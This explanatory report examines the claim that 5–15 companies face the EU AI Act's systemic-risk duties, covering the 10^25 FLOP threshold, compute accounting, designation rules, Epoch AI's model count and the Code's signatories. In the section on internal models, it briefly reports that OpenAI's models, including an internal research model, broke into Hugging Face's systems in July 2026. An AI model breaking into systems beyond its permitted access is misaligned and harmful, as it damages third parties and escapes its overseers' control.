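# The estimate that 5–15 companies face the EU AI Act's systemic-risk rules

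## What the estimate says and where it came from

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 August 2024, places extra safety duties on companies that provide the most capable AI models. Policy explainers have put the number of such companies at 5 to 15. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a website about the Act, gives the figure as "5-15 companies worldwide" in its introductory explainer on the EU's Code of Practice for these models. The Act itself sets no number, and the duties apply to any company that meets the legal test.

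### The rules behind the number

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other businesses can build into many products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The provider is the company or body that develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A count of providers therefore includes companies based anywhere in the world if they offer their models in the EU. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) point out in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, a guide from the research organisation RAND, that the rules apply to US companies seeking to operate in the EU market.

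The Act has two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose models. All providers have documentation and copyright duties under Article 53. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, have further duties under Article 55. A model's tier depends mainly on its training compute, which is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers, used to train it. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but the provider can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

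CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties in Article 55(1). The provider must evaluate its model to identify and mitigate systemic risks, assess and mitigate those risks more generally, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model from digital and physical intrusion.

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can follow to show compliance, sets out these obligations in detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes each measure. A company that signs the code must write a framework stating which risks it would and would not accept, and must send regulators a report on the model before release. After release, it must give independent evaluators free access to the model. It must report a serious incident affecting critical infrastructure within two days. It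 must keep its incident reports for at least five years and its records of safety and risk management for at least ten.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, and models that were on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) could have led readers to confuse the first two dates and think that companies had until August 2026 to comply. The year between those dates was a grace period in enforcement. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, promised that during this period it would not treat a signatory as in breach merely because it had not yet implemented every commitment in the Code.

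### From a drafting assumption to a statistic

The range came from the people who wrote the Safety and Security chapter. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code, and nine of them worked on this chapter. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) names the chairs as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and the AI researcher Matthias Samwald, who worked with six vice-chairs. When the final Code came out in July 2025, the nine issued a joint statement, which is now at the top of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They wrote that they had worked "assuming only about 5-15 providers will be subject to the systemic risk obligations", and that they had said so repeatedly, in public and directly to the AI Office.

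The range was public at least four months before that statement. In November 2024 the opening statement of the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) contained no count of companies, and the drafting principles that followed it called only for measures that take account of a provider's size. The Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed on 11 March 2025. According to its opening statement, the Chairs had set up an accompanying website with the text, two lists of frequently asked questions (FAQs) and an explainer. The earliest dated record of the range came two days later, when Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a commentary from the company that hosts much of the world's openly shared AI software, quoted "5-15 companies" from the FAQ.

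Other responses to the same draft confirm the attribution. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, credited the range to "the drafters". The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Toward a Code of Practice for GPAI Models that supports Downstream providers* credited it to the Chairs and linked to their explainer. The Future of Life Institute's own explainer is dated July 2024, but the sentence with the figure describes the final Code, which did not exist until a year later, so the date is not evidence that anyone was using the range in 2024.

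The Chairs' statement has no list of companies and no calculation. The reason they gave for the range was that the Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and only a few companies can have such models at any one time. The range describes how many providers the rules ought to reach if regulators apply the definition as the Chairs understood it. It was a planning assumption for a chapter they wrote to suit a small group of leading developers.

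They did not expect the 10^25 line to deliver that group by itself. In the same paragraph they allowed that the line may have been appropriate when the Act passed and only a handful of models exceeded it, and then warned of estimates that there would be hundreds of such models within a few years. They wanted the Commission to act, by moving the threshold, for instance, or by giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption. So the range came with a condition attached, and anyone who quotes it as a forecast of what the existing threshold will produce has dropped the condition. (Hundreds of models need not mean hundreds of companies, since one developer may release many. The Chairs plainly thought the growth threatened their assumption all the same.)

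The European Commission has been vaguer in its own publications. In its official questions and answers on general-purpose models, it describes systemic-risk models as "developed by a handful of companies". An early copy of that text from December 2024, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), already has the same wording, followed by a proviso that this may change over time. The Commission refers to a "small number of providers" on its main page about the Code, and to a "limited number" in a separate set of answers, last updated in July 2026.

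These phrases are compatible with 5 to 15 but weaker. "Handful" is qualified by "currently", so it describes the market as it stood. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the drafters' range holds "at any given point in time in the future". It is fairly easy to defend a count of a handful of companies in December 2024, but a maximum of fifteen for as long as the rules last is a much stronger claim, which the Commission has not made on any of these pages.

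### What a training run at the line costs

The Chairs did not show how they arrived at the range, so its factual basis has to be inferred. It was most likely the short list of developers that people in the field then knew or believed to be above the threshold. The Chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models subject to the duties. In the same month, The Star's report on the rules for systemic-risk and other foundation models mentioned Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the French company Mistral. Those five companies would account for the bottom of the range. The range seems to extend to 15 to allow for newcomers and for developers whose training compute was less well known, though that is a guess about the drafters' thinking.

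The cost of training was the other reason to expect few companies. The European Commission estimated that training a model at the threshold would cost tens of millions of euros, more than most businesses and nearly all universities can afford.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already worked the sum out and drawn the opposite conclusion. On 28 March 2024, more than a year before the final Code, Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, priced a run on Nvidia's H100, then the company's latest chip for AI training. The calculation goes like this:

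- Using FP8, a low-precision number format that speeds up training, the chip performs at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second.
- No training run keeps its chips fully busy. At 40% efficiency the rate falls to 8 × 10^14 a second, or 2.88 × 10^18 an hour.
- Dividing 10^25 by that hourly rate gives about 3.47 million chip-hours.
- At a bulk rental price of $2 an hour, the run costs $6.94 million.
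- Adding half as much again for bugs and hardware trouble brings the total to $10.4 million.

Clark also estimated that a run ten times as large would cost $119 million on older A100 chips. A tenth of that is about $12 million, or $18 million with the same allowance for problems.

Clark included the larger run for comparison with the United States, where an executive order by President Biden had set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Clark estimated that a run of that size cost about $104 million and that very few American companies had probably spent that much on one model. Many companies had spent more than $10 million, and Clark guessed that Mistral was one of them, with its Mistral Large model. Clark therefore predicted that the EU would have to regulate "far more companies/AI systems" than it had expected when it drafted the law.

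Clark's assumptions are favourable. A developer that trained in the more common 16-bit format would get roughly half the speed from the same chip and pay about $21 million. That is within the Commission's estimate of tens of millions, so the two estimates are closer than they look. Both cover only the rental bill for one training run and leave out the researchers' salaries, the data and earlier experiments, so a company would need more than $10 million to reach the frontier.

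Even so, the calculation weakens the idea that cost alone would keep the group small. A well-funded start-up can afford ten or twenty million dollars, and the price of a fixed amount of computation falls as chips improve, while the threshold stays fixed until someone changes it. Clark had an interest in the matter, because Anthropic is one of the companies under the rules, but anyone can check each step of the calculation, and the arithmetic is right. The prediction is less precise, because "companies/AI systems" combines two quantities that can grow at very different rates. A developer that releases six models above the threshold adds six to the count of systems but only one to the count of companies.

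### What the number was used to argue

The third draft contained eighteen commitments. Two, on transparency and copyright, applied to all providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission noted that the other sixteen applied only to providers of systemic-risk models. A small software company reading the draft would have found many pages on risk tiers, evaluations and security measures. The range of 5–15 companies was a way to show such readers that almost none of this applied to them.

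Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, used the estimate to answer complaints about red tape in a statement on the draft. Marcus called the mechanism "highly targeted" and cited an analysis by the research group Epoch AI that put about 25 models under the rules at the time. Marcus then gave the drafters' range of 5–15 companies and added that testing, monitoring and transparency cost a small fraction of what it cost to train any such model. This is a reasonable reply so long as the range holds, but Marcus left out the drafters' reason for the range and presented it as something that "will" be the case. The Future of Life Institute's explainer states the figure even more flatly, as "5-15 companies worldwide", which gives readers little reason to suspect that it began as an assumption.

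Hugging Face was not reassured. It said the FAQ used the range, and the prospect of a lighter process for newcomers with fewer resources, to "assuage concerns" that the requirements would hurt open and collaborative development. The company answered that small, focused teams were increasingly building systems with state-of-the-art performance, partly by reusing openly shared work. If that continued, developers would not need to be wealthy to join the leading group. It also objected that the draft's promises of proportionate treatment mostly referred to the level of risk and seldom to the developer's size.

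Hugging Face's underlying complaint was about the duties themselves. The draft required developers to assess four kinds of risk: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. Hugging Face thought only cyberattack risk was concrete enough to measure. For the other three, it argued, a small open developer had no agreed scientific method for proving its diligence, whereas a large company could at least produce some related results. Its judgement about the science dates from March 2025 and is now dated, because by late 2026 government testers were routinely measuring some of these capabilities. Its point about size does not depend on that judgement, since sixteen demanding commitments are harder to meet for a laboratory of thirty people that has trained a very good model than for any of fifteen rich companies.

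The appliedAI Institute for Europe, a Munich non-profit that works with start-ups and public bodies, welcomed the Chairs' public acknowledgement that they expected the section to concern only 5 to 15 well-resourced companies. It doubted their description of the section as friendly to newcomers. If significantly more organisations, particularly European providers, came under the requirements, it expected the AI Office to reconsider whether the obligations were proportionate to the size of the organisations subject to them.

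## How the 10^25 threshold decides who is covered

The legal test starts from capabilities, as the Chairs' range did. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", at least on a par with the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The 10^25 presumption uses compute to approximate such capabilities because, according to Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, people may discover what a model can do only after its release. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, mainly postponed duties for a separate category of high-risk AI systems and did not change the presumption.

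The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain most of the practical detail. They do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a developer must determine whether its model is general-purpose, whether the training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP and whether the model is on the EU market. If all three are true, the developer can still try to rebut the presumption.

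### Whether the model is general-purpose

The Act's requirement of "significant generality" is hard to check, so the Commission offers an indicator. It expects a model to be general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate text or speech, or turn text prompts into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP after estimating the training compute of eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

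The indicator can be wrong in either direction. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets it because it produces text, but the model is too narrow to be general-purpose. A model below 10^23 FLOP can qualify as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. Deciding whether a model is general-purpose seldom affects the count of systemic-risk companies, because a language model at 10^25 FLOP has a hundred times the compute of the indicator. It would matter for a very large specialised model, such as a weather model trained with 10^26 FLOP, which would stay outside the systemic-risk rules if it could only forecast weather.

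### What counts towards 10^25

The presumption depends on cumulative compute, which covers more than the main training run. As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training (the long first run on a mass of data) and the fine-tuning that follows. It also includes generating synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model), unless that data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. If it starts from existing model weights (the learned parameters), it must add the compute used to train them.

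Providers may leave out of a model's compute total any evaluations, safety testing and failed experiments that informed researchers but did not contribute to the model's training. They may also leave out the training of a "parent" model used in distillation, which means training a new model to imitate a stronger one. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a parent and 10^24 to train a smaller model distilled from it. The smaller model's total includes its own training and the compute used to generate the parent's private outputs that it learned from, but none of the 5 × 10^25. It could fall far below the threshold while having much of the parent's ability.

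Every operation counts equally toward the threshold, whatever its numerical precision. An operation in FP8, the format used in Clark's cost estimate, counts as much as a 16-bit operation, which takes about twice as long. Low-precision training therefore makes the threshold cheaper to reach.

### Two worked examples

For a common kind of language model, a simple formula gives the training compute:

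compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

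6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the same figure for training compute, which is nearly four times the threshold.

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needs more care because it is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active at a time. A survey of language models, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), puts the training data at 14.8 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters do any arithmetic on a given token, so they are the ones to use:

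6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Counting only the parameters active for each token puts DeepSeek-V3 at a third of the threshold. With all 671 billion parameters, the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25, which would make the model appear to be at six times the threshold. The Commission's guidelines give the formula only for dense models and do not spell out that only active parameters should be counted, but researchers ordinarily count this way. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does the same for mixture-of-experts models.

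The result covers only pre-training, while the legal test counts cumulative training compute. DeepSeek-V3 would have needed another 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, twice its pre-training compute, to reach the threshold. DeepSeek's figure of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens implies about 2.66 million hours for pre-training, and *Reasoning Beyond Limits* reports 2.788 million for all of training. The later stages therefore added less than 5% to the pre-training hours. The total may not include generating synthetic data, but closing the gap would have required an enormous amount of it.

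### Counting from the hardware

Providers can also work from their chips. The European Commission gives this formula:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

One of the Commission's examples is an image generator trained for 200,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chip. With a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation (the share of peak speed that the chips reach), the training took about 10^23 FLOP.

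This method is unreliable for outsiders because they have to guess the chips' utilisation, which DeepSeek could look up. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. With the Commission's own assumptions for an H100 (989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation), 2.788 million hours come to 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP. But DeepSeek did much of its training in FP8, where the chip's peak is about twice as high, and the same 50% then gives 1.0 × 10^25, right at the threshold. If the first formula's answer of 3.3 × 10^24 is correct, the chips ran at about a sixth of their FP8 peak. In this case, the utilisation an outsider assumes determines which side of the threshold the model falls on.

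Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examined both methods for the Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. The possible ways they list to verify what a provider declares include checking whether the two methods agree, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

The Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute so long as the provider judges the estimate to be accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would not move Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-V3 across the threshold. But a model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could be above it, since the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25.

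### When the provider must notify

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the requirement or of learning that it will. Providers usually learn this in advance, because they reserve computing capacity long before a large training run. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the 10^25 threshold. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking the total, because later training can push the same model over.

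The Commission may therefore know of a model months before the public does. How sure a provider must be before the two-week notification period begins is still somewhat unclear. Erben and colleagues propose that providers notify when they commit resources to pre-training, and want clearer rules on what counts as reasonable certainty. If a provider does not notify, the Commission can classify the model anyway and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

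### Whether the model is on the EU market

A developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model, even for free, for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. It can do this by selling access through an API, offering the model through a chatbot or mobile app, or uploading it to a public repository from which Europeans can download it.

A model used only internally can also be covered. The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it in processes essential to a product or service for others, or in processes that affect the rights of people in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, examined this question after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI had reported that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. Andrš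 warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because they keep it in-house. Including internal models makes it harder for outsiders to count the covered models, but it probably changes the number of covered companies little, since a developer with a secret model above the threshold is likely to sell another that also exceeds it.

A developer can avoid the rules by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use of its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the Commission regards that company as the provider. A developer's withdrawal from Europe therefore does not always reduce the number of companies covered, and could increase it if more than one business brings the model in.

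### Rebutting the presumption

A provider whose model exceeds the threshold may argue, when it notifies the European Commission, that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. It can do this mainly by showing that the model does not match the most advanced ones, using benchmark results, or forecasts if training is not finished. The burden of proof is on the provider, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question. Citing safeguards does not help, because the Commission reasons that a model with good mitigations still poses the risks they address.

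The duties apply until the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted the arguments. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

This procedure is the closest link between the compute threshold and the Chairs' idea of a small leading group. The Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, so a model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP ought to have a better case for an exception as rivals move ahead. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, which favours those only just above it. In principle, older and weaker models could drop out as the frontier advances. But providers have to apply model by model, and the word "exceptionally" suggests that lawmakers expected few to succeed. If companies do not apply, or if the Commission reads the exception narrowly, the covered group will grow with every developer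 that crosses the fixed threshold.

### Designation below the line

DeepSeek-V3 shows why the Act needed a way to cover models below the compute threshold. In DeepSeek's tests, the base version of DeepSeek-V3 beat the base version of Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, with the largest margins in mathematics and programming. But it was trained with less than a tenth of the compute, so it fell below the threshold that Llama 3.1 405B exceeded.

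Read literally, Article 51 already covers any model that matches the most advanced ones, whatever its compute. In practice the European Commission does not expect providers below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or to follow the systemic-risk rules unless it has designated their model. It can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and Annex XIII sets out seven criteria for it to consider:

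- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy use
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- the model's reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end-users

The Commission must also presume that a model has a high impact on the market because of its reach if at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. A cheap and popular model could reach that number with very little training compute. It would not automatically become a systemic-risk model, because reach is one criterion in an overall assessment, but the Commission would have grounds to act against it even if it were far less capable than the most advanced models. For models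 that power AI agents, the Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to the scientific panel. Under Article 90, the panel may send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of members, or 31 of the 60, under Article 18 of the Commission's 2025 regulation on the panel. It must set out the facts and reasons, and the Commission then decides whether to act.

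The duties apply to a designated provider when the Commission informs it of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons. The number of companies covered for models below the threshold therefore depends on how willing the Commission is to use its power of designation.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

Under the European Commission's one-third rule, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes the provider of the modified version only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the new version is one too, and that provider must notify the Commission. Thousands of businesses adapt models that others have trained, and if each of them became a provider, the estimate of 5 to 15 companies would be far too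 low.

A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modification would have to use more than the 10^25 threshold to meet the one-third test. If the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the test for a systemic-risk model becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP. That is about 3.3 × 10^24, as much as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3 from scratch. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The Commission accepts that few modifications meet the test now and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking.

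When a company builds on a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the compute used to train that model counts toward the cumulative total. A company that started from DeepSeek-V3 would therefore appear to cross the threshold after adding about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP of its own. It could become a systemic-risk provider with two-thirds of the compute that a developer starting from scratch would need.

### From models to companies

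Each step so far classifies a model, and Article 52(6) requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade-secret protection. The duties, however, fall on the providers. A company with ten models above the threshold must assess and mitigate the risks of all ten, although the Commission lets it develop some measures once and apply them to every model.

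The European Commission also treats every version that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if the provider markets a later version as new. If a developer completed ten such runs above 10^25 FLOP and sold three versions from each, a technology journalist might count thirty models, while the Commission would count ten. The developer would still count as only one company in the Chairs' range. Outsiders often cannot tell which releases share a run, because developers rarely publish that information.

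Under the same definition, the August 2027 deadline for models marketed before 2 August 2025 also applies to later versions from the same pre-training run. A model released in late 2026 may therefore still have the extra time if an earlier model from its run was on the market before that date. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is above the threshold, and its provider has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance. A company whose models all predate the cut-off can have a systemic-risk model now without having to comply in full until August 2027, so the number of companies with such models can differ from the number that must already comply in full.

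The AI Office has already had to sort companies this way. On 24 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. A company that successfully rebuts the presumption of systemic risk for one model remains in that group if it has another model above the threshold.

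## How many models and companies are above the line

Epoch AI, the research group whose figure of about 25 models Gaia Marcus cited in March 2025, keeps the most thorough public count. It now lists 33 models from 12 developers that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, which puts the number of companies within the range of 5 to 15. But the newest models on the list date from May 2025, and the list includes models whether or not anyone offers them in the EU.

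### How Epoch AI found the models

Epoch AI searched recent releases from leading companies, the top of benchmark rankings, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It reviewed every recent release from seven companies that it knew had enough chips to train a model above the line (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance) and looked more briefly at others. To find lesser-known developers, it looked for models that scored at least as well as the weakest of three early models above the line (GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra). For Chinese developers, it also checked two China-focused leaderboards, using a lower bar based on the scores of models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP.

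Many developers do not publish enough for outsiders to calculate the compute directly. For their language models, Epoch AI worked backwards from test scores:

- It collected scores on standard tests, such as MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science), for models with known training compute.
- For each test, it fitted an S-shaped curve relating compute to score. It used only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because newer models get better scores from the same compute.
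- It found the compute on each curve that matched the undisclosed model's score, and took the median across the tests.

To check the method, Epoch AI hid the known compute of several models and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and two models that belong below the line were placed above it. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP (true figure 7.9 × 10^24), and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 at 2.0 × 10^25 (true figure 6.3 × 10^24). Llama 3.1 405B, the only model in the test that was above the line, was correctly placed there. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, estimated at 4.6 times its true compute, so the method may overestimate the compute of models whose developers get unusually good results from little computation.

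Eight of the 33 models have no compute figure: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and Sora, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 2 and Veo 3. The benchmark method does not suit models like o1 and o3, which do extra computation while answering and so score higher than their training compute would predict. Epoch AI included o1 and o3 because OpenAI had the hardware and had probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. Sora and Veo generate video, which has no standard benchmarks. Epoch AI compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, whose reported training compute is slightly under 10^25 FLOP, and judged that they produced better results.

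Another 22 models are probably below the line, but Epoch AI could not rule them out. For some, the margin of error includes 10^25 FLOP. For others, Epoch AI had too little information to make an estimate but suspected a large training run because of the models' rankings and their developers' resources. If all 22 were above the line, the total would be 55.

### The 33 models by developer

| Developer | Models | Highest estimate (FLOP) | Model with that estimate |
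|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 | GPT-4.5 |
| Google | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Claude Opus 4 |
| xAI | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Grok-3 |
| Meta | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 | Llama 4 Behemoth |
| Zhipu | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 | GLM-4-Plus |
| Mistral | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Mistral Large 2 |
| Inflection | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5 |
| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Doubao-pro |
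| Nvidia | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 | Nemotron-4 340B |
| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Pangu Ultra |
| Aramco | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Metabrain |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models. One model above the line is enough to bring a company under the rules, so most errors in the estimates do not change the number of companies. OpenAI, for example, would still count even if half of its eight entries were wrong.

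The count is less certain for companies with a single model or with estimates close to 10^25 FLOP. The American start-up Inflection reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, but the Act's presumption covers only models above 10^25. It also said that Inflection-2.5 took 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised this figure to 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2. The models from Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco exceed the line by only about 10%, less than the 30% error the Commission allows in a provider's own estimate.

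The number of models may also be slightly higher than the legal count. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The list of 33 treats variants of Llama 3.1 405B similarly, but lists o1, o3 and GPT-4o separately. If OpenAI built o1 or o3 from the same pre-training run as GPT-4o, the Commission would treat them as one model.

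The next table sorts the 33 models by year of release, but it lists Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 4 Behemoth by the year they were announced. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023 and released it in February 2024, and Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in 2025.

| Year | New models | Total models | Developers with a new model | Total developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
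| 2024 | 17 | 21 | 11 | 11 |
| 2025 (to May) | 12 | 33 | 6 | 12 |

Eight developers joined the list in 2024. In the first five months of 2025, the list grew by twelve models but only one new developer, Huawei. Clark's prediction about "companies/AI systems" had therefore come true much more clearly for systems than for companies. The 2025 data favours the Chairs' view that few companies can be at the front at once, although five months is a short period to judge from.

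### Why the count is a floor

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's page still gave the total number of models above the line as 33, eighteen months after the newest models on it came out. It includes no models from 2026, such as Anthropic's Mythos, so the true number is almost certainly higher, even if a few of the 33 do not belong there.

Epoch AI also notes that its data cannot include models that developers never revealed, and that developers often announce a model some time after training it. Its coverage is thinner for models far below the frontier. When it made its forecasts in May 2025, it knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 met its criteria for a notable model. Coverage could also become thinner at 10^25 FLOP as the largest runs grow. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP, used 46 times as much compute as the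 EU threshold. A new company that trains a model just above 10^25 FLOP could push the total past 15 but may attract little attention.

### Which of the twelve the Act covers

Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these developers' models are on the EU market. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by the German news site heise that the Commission declined in September 2026 to say which model versions are available in the EU.

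Seven of the twelve companies are fairly clear cases. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral all sell access to their models in Europe. Meta and Nvidia published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B and Nemotron-4 340B for anyone to download, which also counts as placing a model on the market. Meta had not released Behemoth when Epoch AI made its estimate, but Llama 3.1 405B is enough to include the company.

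The other five are doubtful. Zhipu, a Chinese developer with customers abroad, is probably the most likely of them to be covered. ByteDance built Doubao mainly for the Chinese market, and Aramco developed Metabrain for its own industry. Huawei's Pangu Ultra and the two Inflection models are so close to the line that their place on the list is uncertain regardless of where they are sold. On this reading, between seven and twelve of the companies on Epoch AI's list are covered.

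All 33 models predate August 2025, so providers of any that were already on the EU market have until August 2027 to comply. The list therefore cannot show which companies must comply in full now.

Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek have no model among the 33, but some of them have probably crossed the line since. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B would have needed only about 27% more compute to reach 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 had a third of the compute required, and a model with the same 37 billion active parameters would need about 45 trillion training tokens to reach the line. With about 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta and DeepSeek used, a model reaches it at about 111 billion active parameters. A well-funded company could do that in one new generation of models.

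If all five have crossed the line and offer their models in Europe, the total rises from the seven clear cases to twelve, which is still within the Chairs' range. Adding the five doubtful cases brings it to seventeen. So whether the maximum of 15 still holds may depend on companies with little or no business in Europe.

### Who signed the Safety and Security chapter

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists the Code's signatories, which provides official evidence to compare with Epoch AI's estimates. Twenty-one organisations have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The chapter, which covers systemic-risk models, therefore has 22 signatories, more than the upper estimate of 15 companies.

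Most of the 22 signatories probably have no systemic-risk model. Only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI are also among Epoch AI's twelve developers. Amazon and Microsoft could plausibly have one too. The other signatories include the French open-source company LINAGORA, the Italian telecoms company Fastweb and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs. Signing the whole Code places little burden on a company without a systemic-risk model, because the safety commitments do not yet apply to it.

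xAI's signature is better evidence. It chose only the chapter that concerns systemic-risk models and must show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. A company would have little reason to do that unless it expected the systemic-risk rules to apply to it.

Seven of Epoch AI's twelve developers are missing from the list of signatories: Meta, Nvidia, Inflection, ByteDance, Zhipu, Huawei and Aramco. Bertuzzi, in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, calls Meta the notable exception among leading Western laboratories. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties as one that signs, so the list omits some companies that the rules cover. It also includes some that the rules don't cover.

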